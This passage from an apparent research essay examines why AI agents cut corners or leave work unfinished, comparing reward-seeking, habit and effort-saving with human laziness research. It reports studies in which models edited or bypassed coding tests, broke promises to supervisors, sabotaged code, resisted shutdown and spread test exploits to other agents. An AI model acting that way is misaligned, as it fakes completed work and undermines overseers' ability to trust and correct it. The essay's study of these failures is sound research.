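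The evidence about human raters is much weaker. Singhal blames developers for overcorrecting for raters' preference for long answers. Ma and Liu suggest that raters may have marked down long-winded answers, perhaps to save reading time. Raters could have favored or penalized length, depending on the company and the task, but neither Singhal nor Ma and Liu give data on what raters rewarded in the models that users complained about. A developer could test whether training on ratings makes a model leave work unfinished by giving it the same long tasks before and after that training.

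Aider's results fit the idea that models leave out code because they imitate human writing. Programmers who explain a change to a colleague often omit the unchanged code, which the colleague can fill in. A unified diff is usually input for a program, which can't fill anything in. Aider suggests that this format makes the model act less as if it were talking to a person, and lazy comments did become less common when the model used it. But the formats also differ in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate imitation. A cleaner test would count placeholder comments in the output of a model trained only on existing text, without reward training. If it left out code just as often, rewards for brevity would not be needed to explain the habit.

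## Whether rewarded shortcuts become a lasting motive

When an agent that earned reward by taking shortcuts faces a task unlike any in its training, what it does depends on what it learned. It may have learned habits that are triggered by familiar situations. It may have learned to work out what earns reward and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Or it may have learned to avoid work. All three agents would submit the same empty report on the tick-box invoice form, so researchers would have to change the situation to tell them apart.

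| New situation | Habit | Reward-seeking | Effort-saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same form, but the agent learns that only opened invoices earn points | Still submits an empty report | Opens every invoice | Opens few or none |
| Unfamiliar task with a different loophole | Works honestly unless something looks familiar | Looks for the loophole | Uses the loophole if it saves work |
| Exploit takes longer than honest work but is more likely to score | Does whichever is more familiar | Uses the exploit | Works honestly |

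A real agent may be a mixture. One simple way to describe the mixture is

log-odds of taking the exploit = h + r × (extra reward expected) − e × (extra effort)

where both extras compare the exploit with honest work. The number h is the strength of the habit, r is how much expected reward matters to the agent's choice, and e is how much effort matters. A pure creature of habit has r = 0 and e = 0.

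### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, strictly defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing it without reward. Turner doubts that RL will usually produce such an agent.

Suppose the reward in Turner's trash example comes from a person pressing a button. Early in training, the reward can strengthen only the network's computations about trash, bins and arm movements, because the network has none about the button yet. By the time the robot understands the button, it already pursues clean floors. If it pressed the button itself, the reward would train it to press buttons and the floors would stay dirty, so it has a reason not to press it.

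Turner answers the objection that training selects agents that get high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours robots that go to red objects as much as robots that want reward. People don't aim for genetic fitness, even though evolution selected for it. Textbook proofs that RL finds the highest-reward policy don't support the objection either, because they assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

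The argument is a good answer to the claim that RL produces reward maximisers by definition. It is weaker for language models, which are trained on text about tests, graders and rewards before RL begins. If a model is already reasoning about what the grader checks when it receives a reward, the reward can strengthen that reasoning. The 2022 essay does not analyse the effect of this earlier training, and Turner has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely.

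Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives a reason why training might produce reward-seeking rather than a collection of habits. Training strengthens a habit such as editing a test file only on the kind of task where it helps, but it strengthens working out what scores well on nearly every task, because that helps almost everywhere. Turner's essay concedes that training on a broad range of tasks could have this effect, but adds that it also strengthens the rewarded activities themselves. The two therefore disagree about which pattern a network learns more easily, and neither argument can settle that. Redwood Research calls it far from certain that reward-seeking agents will arise.

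If reward-seeking arises, it may be hard to train away. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a 2026 list from the AI testing group Apollo Research, points out that a developer can't reward a model for not trying to get reward. A penalty can correct a model that has guessed wrong about what the grader rewards, but it may only teach the model to guess better.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

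The best test so far is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers changed what a model believed its grader rewarded and measured whether the model's behaviour changed too.

Telling the model the grader's preferences in a prompt would not have been reliable. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the grader's preferences as fact. The documents never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the models could not simply copy the behaviour.

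The researchers made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader rewards one thing while another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. In the formula above, this swap ideally changes only the reward the model expects, so subtracting one copy's log-odds from the other's cancels habit and effort.

The researchers applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points in its RL training, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with odds ratios calculated from the published percentages.

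| Version of o3 | Learned that the grader rewards finishing | Learned that the grader rewards honesty | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 68 |

A fixed habit of finishing tasks would not produce the late version's 78-point gap. Saving effort doesn't explain the gap well either, because a model that broke its promise still had to do the coding, while an honest model could stop and report that it was stuck.

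In tests on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the models similarly came to follow the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law increasingly often as RL went on. Their preferences among the other three changed much less, so later models were not simply becoming more responsive to whatever the documents described.

Training on exploits had a similar effect. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned through RL to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On one style choice, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 percentage points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b had learned something broader than that one trick.

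The method has weaknesses. When the researchers trained a model to please users, the model still scored as leaning towards the grader on three of four tests. They blame weak training, which is plausible but means that changes in the gap are more trustworthy than its absolute size. The evidence about ordinary RL also comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks.

These results don't refute Turner's essay either. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader affect what it does, which is a much weaker condition than preferring reward to the finished task. In the promise test, the rewarded choice also finished the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, describes an example closer to Turner's definition. A user asked a late version of o3 for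 a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. Turner's definition requires an agent to make such choices reliably, which a single transcript can't show.

### What reasoning about graders can show

Models sometimes write about their graders without being asked to. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that o3 reasoned more about rewards, graders and monitoring as RL training went on. The increase also appeared in a test where its reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain it.

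A model can reason about a grader without acting on that reasoning. In another test, o3 wrote more and more about what might earn reward, but its rate of misconduct ended up about where it had started. The critical post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* objects that any capable model will consider where its input came from. Doing so doesn't necessarily mean the model is preoccupied with reward.

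The absence of such reasoning also proves little. On a test that gives models an incentive to falsify records, the share of o3's responses with reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% at the end of this RL phase to 2.7% in the released model, while misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

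### From harmless exploits to other misconduct

A lasting motive should show up outside the tasks that produced it. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 and three other models on over a thousand examples of harmless exploits in small tasks, such as writing poems or simple functions. The models then exploited new tasks and preferred less knowledgeable graders. GPT-4.1 also gave harmful advice and tried to avoid being shut down, although none of the training examples showed either behavior.

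The models learned by copying examples, with no reward involved, so their preference for weak graders may come from imitating the sort of character who cheats, even though it looks like reward-seeking.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat coding tests, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, and then used RL to train it on coding tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat ended the test program early with a signal that meant success. Another returned an object that counted as equal to any expected answer. The model learned to cheat. It also began to sabotage code and cooperate with malicious users, though the training had not rewarded either behavior.

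OpenAI found no misconduct when it ran some of Anthropic's tests on o3, which suggests that a model can reason a great deal about reward without developing the wider misconduct. This finding doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because o3 had rarely succeeded at exploiting its tasks during the relevant training.

Anthropic's researchers also told the model during training that the exploit was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to exploit the tests, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. What the model learned therefore depended on both what earned reward and whether cheating meant disobeying someone.

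The method may not work as well on reward-seeking. In its list, Apollo predicts that permission would slow the growth of reward-seeking but not stop it, and could speed it up if the model had not noticed a conflict between the reward and what its developers wanted. Apollo had not tested this when it published the list.

### Misconduct that waits for a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that such remedies can leave misconduct in place and make it harder to find. They trained models on a mix of ordinary helpful conversations and code with hidden security flaws, then asked unrelated questions, such as how to make money quickly. In half the tests, they also told the models to put the answer in a code template. The table gives the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers.

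| Model | Insecure code in training | No cue | Code template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who tested the models only with ordinary questions would have concluded that the misconduct was almost gone. Misconduct also remained in a model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, and a code-related cue could bring it out.

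Inoculation prompting had the same problem. After training, the instruction that permitted misconduct could trigger it, and so could harmless instructions with a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. The effect was generally weaker when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how companies use the method.

This resembles habit in that familiar cues trigger the behaviour. But the misconduct went well beyond anything in the training data, so the habit must be broader than repeating a particular action. The experiments used insecure code, poisonous recipes and lies rather than exploits that earned reward. They therefore show how these remedies can fail, but not how often they fail for reward hacking.

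A model can also learn a shortcut that it was never rewarded for taking. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a 2026 essay, describes an experiment called "Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels". The experimenters had a model write programs under a prompt that allowed it to treat faulty tests specially, then removed every answer that did so. They trained a model on the remaining honest answers, without the prompt, and it exploited tests far more often than before. The reasoning that accompanied the honest answers sometimes considered the shortcut, and training seems to have strengthened that reasoning. This fits Turner's view that training reinforces the thinking behind an action as well as its result.

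### Exploits that pass from one agent to another

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (September 2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues tested whether one agent could pick up exploits from another. They first trained four small open models much as Anthropic had, and all four learned to cheat. In one set of runs, the prompt described the cheats and either encouraged or prohibited them. Prohibiting the cheats delayed and reduced cheating but did not prevent it.

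The researchers then gave other models several passing programs that a cheating model had written for different tasks, and asked these models to solve new tasks. They counted a program as an exploit only if it contained a known cheat, passed the faulty checker and failed a stricter one. The table shows the results when the cheating model's usual trick was a configuration file that marked failed tests as passed.

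| Model receiving the programs | Exploits after 3 programs | Exploits after 10 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

These numbers don't show that the receiving models acquired a motive. The models' parameters never changed, and they may have taken the configuration file for a normal part of the project. A cruder trick that ended the test program spread less. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because the file looks like a reusable test setup, while an exit command seems unrelated to the task.

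An exploit can nevertheless persist in a group whose members have no motive to cheat. Suppose each agent sees k earlier programs, copies an exploit with probability θ if one of them contains it, and otherwise solves the task honestly with probability u. While exploits are rare, their share of the passing programs is multiplied at each handover by roughly

k × θ / u

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, the factor is 0.63 on an easy task (u = 0.8), so the exploit dies out, and 1.67 on a hard task (u = 0.3), so it spreads. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern. Honest solutions generally diluted the exploits across the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks several chains of agents kept cheating after the agent that first cheated had left.

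An exploit lasts longer if it enters another model's training. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* (2026) reports that training a student model on a cheating teacher model made the student cheat more. Learning one exploit also generally helped models discover others, which is hard to explain as a habit tied to a single task. The article gives no rates, so the size of these effects is unclear.

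### Would a lazy AI stay lazy?

None of these experiments trained a model to avoid work as a goal in itself. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* argues against relying on such a model to be safer than a tireless one, even though a lazy model might seem unlikely to make the effort to take over the world. The article appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of highly capable AI.

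An aversion to effort limits only the work an agent does itself. MIRI gives the example of a lazy person who could create a hard-working servant and, hating work, has every reason to do so. Suppose a job takes an agent 100 units of effort, or 5 units if it instructs a helper that then spends 300. Delegating saves the agent 95 units but raises the total effort from 100 to 305. A more capable agent can also accomplish more with the same effort.

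MIRI grants that training could produce a model that talks and acts like a lazy person. It predicts that this laziness would be superficial and would not last as the model became capable enough to, say, cure cancer. Its reason is that pursuing a goal is a simpler pattern than pursuing it a little, without trying too hard or building anything that tries harder.

The delegation argument is persuasive for an agent that counts only its own effort. If the agent also counted its helper's effort, delegating would take 305 units of effort instead of 100, and the agent would do the job itself. The claim about simplicity is more speculative. It assumes that training tends to find the simplest general pattern, and that a very capable system will apply that pattern consistently. MIRI cites no experiment, and it is discussing systems far more capable than today's.

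Existing evidence shows that length penalties readily make models write less, but not that the models acquire a lasting motive to save effort. A model that keeps writing less after the penalty is removed could be doing so out of habit. To test for a motive, an experimenter could train an agent with a penalty on each of its own steps, then give it an unfamiliar task and a helper whose steps carry no penalty. If the agent delegated even when this made the whole job much longer, that would be a small-scale example of MIRI's servant problem. If it also avoided creating work for the helper, that would count against MIRI's prediction, though only for agents of that ability.

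MIRI claims that laziness would be unstable in a superintelligence. This claim is also not meant to explain why current agents cut corners, and it could be true however lazy a coding assistant is.

### Agents that never learned to stop

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* proposes nearly the opposite problem, that RL teaches agents to continue when they should give up. Suppose a coding agent has run out of honest ways to solve a task. A human programmer would go back to whoever assigned it, but many training tasks may have no simulated user to consult. Reporting failure then earns 0. If continuing gives even a 1% chance of finding an exploit that earns 1 point, it earns 0.01 on average, so training favours continuing.

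This assumes that the penalty for effort is close to zero. With a penalty of 0.02 per step, a single extra step would subtract more reward than the exploit added on average, and training would favour stopping. A small change in the reward could therefore make the same agent look tireless or lazy.

If success earned 1 and giving up always earned 0.3, an agent with a 20% chance of solving a task would do better to quit. The designer therefore has to reward giving up only when the task is impossible. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that it is, and would have a 40% chance of success otherwise. Giving up is then worth 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and trying is worth 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the agent should give up. If it is only 50% sure, giving up is worth 0.15 and trying is worth 0.20, so it should continue.

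The essay argues that developers probably include some impossible tasks in training, but mostly ones where the problem shows up quickly, such as a missing file. An agent trained on these could learn to report problems early in a task but never after hours of work. Companies also buy training tasks from many suppliers, and these tasks may differ in whether they reward an agent for asking for clarification or objecting to a request. If the agent can't find a rule that works across all of them, continuing with the task may be the most dependable choice.

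The author acknowledges having no direct evidence that simulated users are as poor or inconsistent as this requires. The essay does cite indirect evidence that some tasks can push agents towards exploits. In an OpenAI audit of a well-known coding benchmark, 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for features that the instructions never mentioned. But that benchmark was for measuring models, and the tasks companies use in training may be better or worse.

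Consistent with the argument, permission to skip impossible tasks nearly ended the cheating in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' article-summary setting but helped less with programming, where RL may have rewarded persistence most. But users also complain about assistants that quit early, so agents have not learned to persist everywhere. The essay suggests that people's experiences differ because their requests resemble different training tasks, which would make persistence a habit rather than a general motive.

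A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same mix of possible and impossible tasks, but rewarding only one for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, including after a long attempt. If only the other copy kept searching for exploits on new impossible tasks, the likely cause would be the missing reward for stopping.

### Experiments that separate the motives

An exploit that takes longer than honest work is useful evidence about a model's motive only if both are equally likely to score. Højmark and colleagues describe a version of o3 that added unrelated code because a hidden grading file checked for it. This is evidence against an effort-saving motive and is consistent with reward-seeking, but the researchers picked the example by hand.

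A cleaner experiment would use a task with an honest solution that takes 20 steps and an exploit that takes either 5 steps or 50, where the honest solution and the exploit are both certain to pass. An effort-saving agent should use the short exploit and avoid the long one. An agent driven by habit and a reward-seeking agent should each use the two exploits about equally often, the latter because neither exploit would score higher than the honest solution.

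The experimenter would then separate habit from reward-seeking by changing what the agent believed about the grader. A reward-seeking agent should abandon the exploit once it learned that the exploit no longer raised its score, while an agent acting from habit would keep using it at first. Repeating the test on an unfamiliar kind of task should weaken habit more than reward-seeking.

The comparison is harder to interpret if a reward-seeking agent was trained with a length penalty, because it might choose the 5-step exploit expecting short answers to score better. The experimenter would need to convince it that length no longer counted, perhaps with synthetic documents like those Højmark and colleagues used. If it still chose the shorter route on unfamiliar tasks where both routes were equally likely to succeed, that would be much better evidence of a motive to save effort than leaving a job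 unfinished.

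## How this differs from human laziness

Psychologists have often run a very similar experiment on people. They keep the reward the same, vary the work, and record which option people choose. The results show how people avoid effort, which gives us a baseline for comparing agents.

### How psychologists measure the cost of effort

In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that if two courses of action have led to the same reward equally often, an animal will gradually learn to take the less laborious one. He called this the law of less work. The evidence for it came almost entirely from physical work.

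*Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people also avoid mental effort. In its demand selection task, a person repeatedly chooses between two decks of cards. Each card shows a coloured number, and the colour determines whether the person must judge the number as odd or even, or as above or below five. The rule changes on 90% of cards in one deck and 10% in the other. Neither deck pays more, but people tended to choose the one with fewer changes.

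Kool and colleagues found this preference across six experiments. Neither a wish to avoid mistakes nor a wish to finish sooner fully explained it. It also appeared in people who had not noticed that one deck was harder, so a person can avoid effort without deciding to.

Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured the cost of mental effort in money. Their participants practised the n-back, a memory task in which they watch a series of items and say whether each one matches the item n places earlier. They then chose between repeating the easy 1-back for less money and doing a harder version, up to the 6-back, for more. The researchers adjusted the offers until participants found both options equally attractive. If someone is indifferent between $1.40 for the 1-back and $2 for the 4-back, the extra effort costs that person 60 cents.

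This price rose with difficulty. It was higher for older adults than for younger ones, and lower for people who said they enjoy thinking.

### Why effort costs people anything

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The Expected Value of Control*, propose that the brain chooses how hard to concentrate by estimating

value of control = Σ (probability of outcome × value of outcome) − cost of control

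The sum covers every possible outcome of a given level of concentration. Suppose a proofreader finds an error 70% of the time when skimming and 90% when concentrating, and the extra effort of concentrating is equivalent to losing 30 cents. If finding the error pays $1, skimming is worth 70 cents and concentrating is worth 60, so the proofreader skims. If it pays $2, the values are $1.40 and $1.50, so the proofreader concentrates.

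The formula has the same form as a task reward minus a length penalty. But a developer can read the penalty in the training code, while psychologists have to infer people's aversion to effort from their choices, and they disagree about why it exists.

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) argue in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* that the feeling of effort reflects what else a person could be doing. Attention is limited, so homework should feel harder with a phone on the desk. A language model in the middle of a task usually has no other task to switch to. Its computer could be serving other customers, but the company bears that cost, which affects the model only if training includes it.

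Another explanation is that people avoid effort to save energy. This fits physical effort well. Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) used a leg brace to change which step rate took the least energy, and people shifted to the new rate even though it saved less than 5%. The explanation fits mental effort less well, because hard thinking adds little to the energy the brain already uses at rest. In a joint study of about 2,000 people, 23 laboratories tested a related theory, that self-control draws on a limited supply, and found an average effect close to zero (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016).

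People also value effort. They climb mountains for no pay and prize what they have worked for, which Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) call the effort paradox. In an experiment by Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), people who had assembled an IKEA box bid 63% more for it than people offered one already assembled. A plain length penalty gives effort no such value, since every extra token lowers the reward.

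### Laziness as a trait

Personality psychologists treat laziness as part of low conscientiousness and rarely measure it by itself. Conscientiousness is one of the five broad traits in the most widely used model of personality. On the Big Five Inventory, a common questionnaire, people who agree that they tend to be lazy get a lower conscientiousness score.

Such scores modestly predict grades and job performance, but they are poor predictors of behavior on any one occasion. Mischel and Peake (1982) recorded college students' punctuality, attendance, note-taking and similar habits. Students behaved fairly consistently in repeated situations of the same kind, but the correlation between different kinds of situation averaged only about 0.1, so a student who skips lectures may still keep a tidy room.

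Fatigue, depression and procrastination can look like laziness, but they differ from it. Rest relieves fatigue. Depression can take away the expectation that anything will be rewarding. Procrastinators delay something they intend to do, while expecting to be worse off for it, and may work hard at something else in the meantime. Steel's 2007 review of procrastination research found a correlation of −0.62 between procrastination and conscientiousness, so in practice procrastination and laziness overlap a good deal.

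Some reluctance to do mental work seems to be normal, since people in the card experiments avoided it even when exhaustion, illness or a similar obstacle wasn't the reason. Still, the social psychologist Devon Price argues in *Laziness Does Not Exist* (2021) that there is nearly always a better explanation than laziness, such as exhaustion, illness or an obstacle that others can't see. That is a sensible warning against judging people by their output.

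People also do less in groups, which psychologists call social loafing. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) asked people to shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones. Those who believed one other person was shouting with them reached 82% of their solo effort, and those who believed there were five others reached 74%. The lazy agent in a team of trained agents differs from these people because it can fall idle even when it isn't penalized for effort.

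### Harder problems take both of them longer

People and reasoning models do share one measurable pattern. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more reasoning on the problems that took people longer. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested whether changing the reasoning-effort setting would alter this pattern. They gave two open OpenAI models six kinds of problem, including arithmetic, logic and judgments about causes, at low, medium and high effort.

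At every setting, average reasoning length and average human response time had a correlation of about 0.89 across the six tasks. Within each task, the correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 and barely changed between settings. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models also wrote more for the harder version of an arithmetic problem, such as one with three numbers to add instead of two.

The stability is weak evidence about what happens when effort changes, because the setting hardly changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, average length was almost the same at low and high effort. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as a ceiling on reasoning, and that training determines how much reasoning each problem gets. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* reports the opposite for newer models on longer tasks, where the setting acted more like a multiplier.

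Neither result is much evidence of laziness, because a hard-working person also takes longer over harder problems. Response time measures how much work someone did, whereas the demand selection task measures whether they would rather avoid it.

### Where an agent's reluctance comes from

Training can discourage extra work, as the length penalties did. Without a penalty, the speaker in the speaker-listener experiments wrote almost as much as it could. Economists study human effort with deliberately dull "real-effort" tasks, which assume that people would rather not do the work. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tests GPT, Gemini and Claude models on such tasks and finds that performance depends largely on the model's tier and not on which company made it. The differences in performance therefore seem to reflect ability rather than willingness.

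In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a demand selection task for language models. They offered 20 models a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as 5 items or 10, then had each model do the version it picked. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting alphabetically or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors.

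Models generally chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, even after the researchers accounted for output length. The difference was larger in more capable models. Among models that reason before answering, the more capable ones more often chose both longer creative tasks and shorter tedious ones.

These models seem to be choosing between kinds of work. If they only wanted to write less, they should have preferred short creative tasks too. Their behavior is closer to boredom than to laziness, at least as a description of their choices. Similarly, a person might put off filing their expenses but happily spend all evening on a crossword.

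The cause is less clear. Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them, and point out that training often rewards models for tedious work. But models also learn from a great deal of writing in which people complain about tedious work, so they may be imitating us. They may also be avoiding mistakes, since sorting 160 words offers more chances to make a definite mistake than sorting 80, while an extra metaphor can hardly be wrong. Kool and colleagues checked for this in people, and it should be checked in models too.

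The researchers also report that models seek "leisure". They let models write about anything they liked, then created questions that would elicit similar answers. Nearly every model preferred these questions to all the other kinds. For most people, though, leisure involves a break from work, while the models still had to write an answer.

### Something like fatigue

Agents sometimes do less as a job goes on. *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agent set-ups on 75 machine-learning competitions, where an agent keeps running experiments to improve its score. Responses were on average 30–45% shorter in hours three to five than in the first two hours, and improvements were rarer.

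Li and colleagues expected the opposite because finding further gains should take more thought. But writing the first version of a program may take more text than adjusting it later, and response length is only an indirect measure of reasoning.

Their remedy was to have two agents take turns on the same files, each starting with an empty context after at most five experiments. Responses then kept 86.4% of their early length, compared with 60.7% for matched single agents. Unlike a tired person, an agent given a fresh session needs no time to recover. The swap also brought in a different model, so the empty context may not explain the whole difference.

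*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) uses the word "fatigue" for a different kind of decline. It tracks how models of 1 to 13 billion parameters lose attention to the prompt, how far their internal representations drift, and whether their uncertainty about the next token leaves a healthy range. All three can make the output worse without making the model reluctant to continue.

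Fatigue also changes what people choose. Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) had people do mental work for more than six hours. By the end, those given the harder version had more glutamate, a signalling chemical, in a part of the brain that supports cognitive control, and they chose easy, immediate rewards more often.

These experiments don't show whether a model ever finds work unpleasant, and neither do a model's own reports. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Nahum, Sklar and colleagues had five older models rate their motivation from 0 to 100. The models gave low scores to repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, and usually chose the tasks they had rated higher. The ratings were therefore not random, but a model trained on human writing could produce them whether or not it felt anything. Nahum and colleagues say the ratings don't imply inner experience. Wang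 and colleagues likewise define a preference as a disposition to choose, which doesn't settle whether the model feels anything.

### Do agents have a stable work ethic?

If laziness were a trait of a particular model, it should show up across tasks. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looked for such traits in 27,803 recorded runs by 80 models. The researchers measured 318 features, such as how often an agent plans, checks its work or uses certain kinds of words. They kept the features that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks, and different between models.

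Of the 318 features, 179 were stable within a task, but only 118 of those were also consistent across tasks. After the last test, 79 remained. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of features that rise and fall together, reduced these to six traits:

| Trait | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Planful | States its next step and returns to planning often |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has seen before acting |
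| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" |
| Energetic | Describes its own checking with phrases such as "Great, I can see" |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "never", "all" and "always" |

None of these is a measure of diligence. "Responsible" and "energetic" describe a style of writing. Zhao and colleagues match "planful" and "deliberate" to conscientiousness. More planful models succeeded more often (correlation 0.38), but an agent can announce every step and still leave half the job undone.

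This doesn't show that all models are equally diligent. The analysis was unlikely to find a trait like diligence because its features described types of action and wording, not how much of the requested work an agent finished. A better test would be to measure the share of items each model leaves undone on many kinds of task and check whether the same models leave the most undone each time.

Zhao and colleagues also gave the models a personality questionnaire. Models that scored higher on conscientiousness planned hardly any more in practice, and the correlation of 0.12 could easily be due to chance. In people, such correlations are usually around 0.3.

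### What makes people and agents try harder

People work harder when their effort earns money. DellaVigna and Pope (2018) had thousands of people press two keys alternately for ten minutes. Participants averaged about 1,500 points with no bonus, about 2,000 when every 100 points earned them a cent, and about 1,900 when the cent went to charity.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried something similar on seven language models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first ranked each model's preferences by having it choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as policies or saving the lives of different groups. Then they asked it to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and said a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Three other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promise. The table shows how often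 the first version in each pair won, where 50% is chance.

| Comparison | First version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong plea for effort, against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

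So the models could produce better work, but promising them an outcome they ranked highly didn't lead them to do so. The plea for effort also made the texts longer, and judges tended to prefer longer texts, so length may explain part of that gain. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed.

Nahum and colleagues similarly found that promising a model $1,000 made it more likely to choose a task but didn't reliably improve its work. Telling it that the task was probably too hard and that there was "no point in trying hard" did make its work worse. They describe this as demotivation, but the model may simply have been obeying the prompt, which comes close to an instruction not to try.

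However, the nearest equivalent to pay is the reward in training, which shaped these models in a way that a promise in a prompt did not. Models respond strongly to that reward. A late version of o3 also changed how often it broke a promise depending on what it believed about its grader. A reward-seeking model could therefore ignore a cash prize and still work hard for a score.

### Knowing better and doing it anyway

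A person being lazy often knows they are falling short. There is some evidence that AI systems know this when they take shortcuts, since o3 told METR, when asked, that one of its exploits went against the user's wishes. The evidence is much weaker for agents that stop early, because the incidents with unfinished work don't show whether the agent had registered that anything was missing.

The best evidence that an agent can recognise the right course and not take it comes from agents that did unnecessary work. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone, apart from tests and comments. Five models changed it anyway in 35–65% of cases. The table shows how often two of them correctly left it alone under different instructions.

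| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

In 79.5% of runs with the third instruction, Claude recognised that the bug was already fixed, but it left the code alone in only 65.5%. In at least 14% of runs, it therefore recognised the fix and edited the code anyway. These figures depend on another model's imperfect reading of each run. The instruction also told Claude to fix the bug, so it may have followed the instruction despite what it had found. With the fourth instruction, Claude recognised the fix at almost the same rate, in 81.0% of runs, but left the code alone in nearly all of them.

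An agent trying to save effort would have taken the chance to stop. Gloaguen and colleagues call the pattern an action bias and suggest that it comes from training on tasks that nearly always require a change, though they didn't test this by changing the training. Their explanation fits the argument that RL doesn't teach agents when to give up. More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at the highest setting, a difference well within the margin of error.

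"Action bias" doesn't describe all their results, though. In another test, the code contained a failed attempt at a fix, so it still needed work. Claude edited it in only 29.3% of cases, less often than it edited code that was already correct. These bugs were harder, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but a simple urge to act would not produce this difference. The agents may have trusted the earlier fix without checking it properly. The fourth instruction made that worse, and Claude's edit rate fell to 18.7%.

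### Too much work on easy jobs

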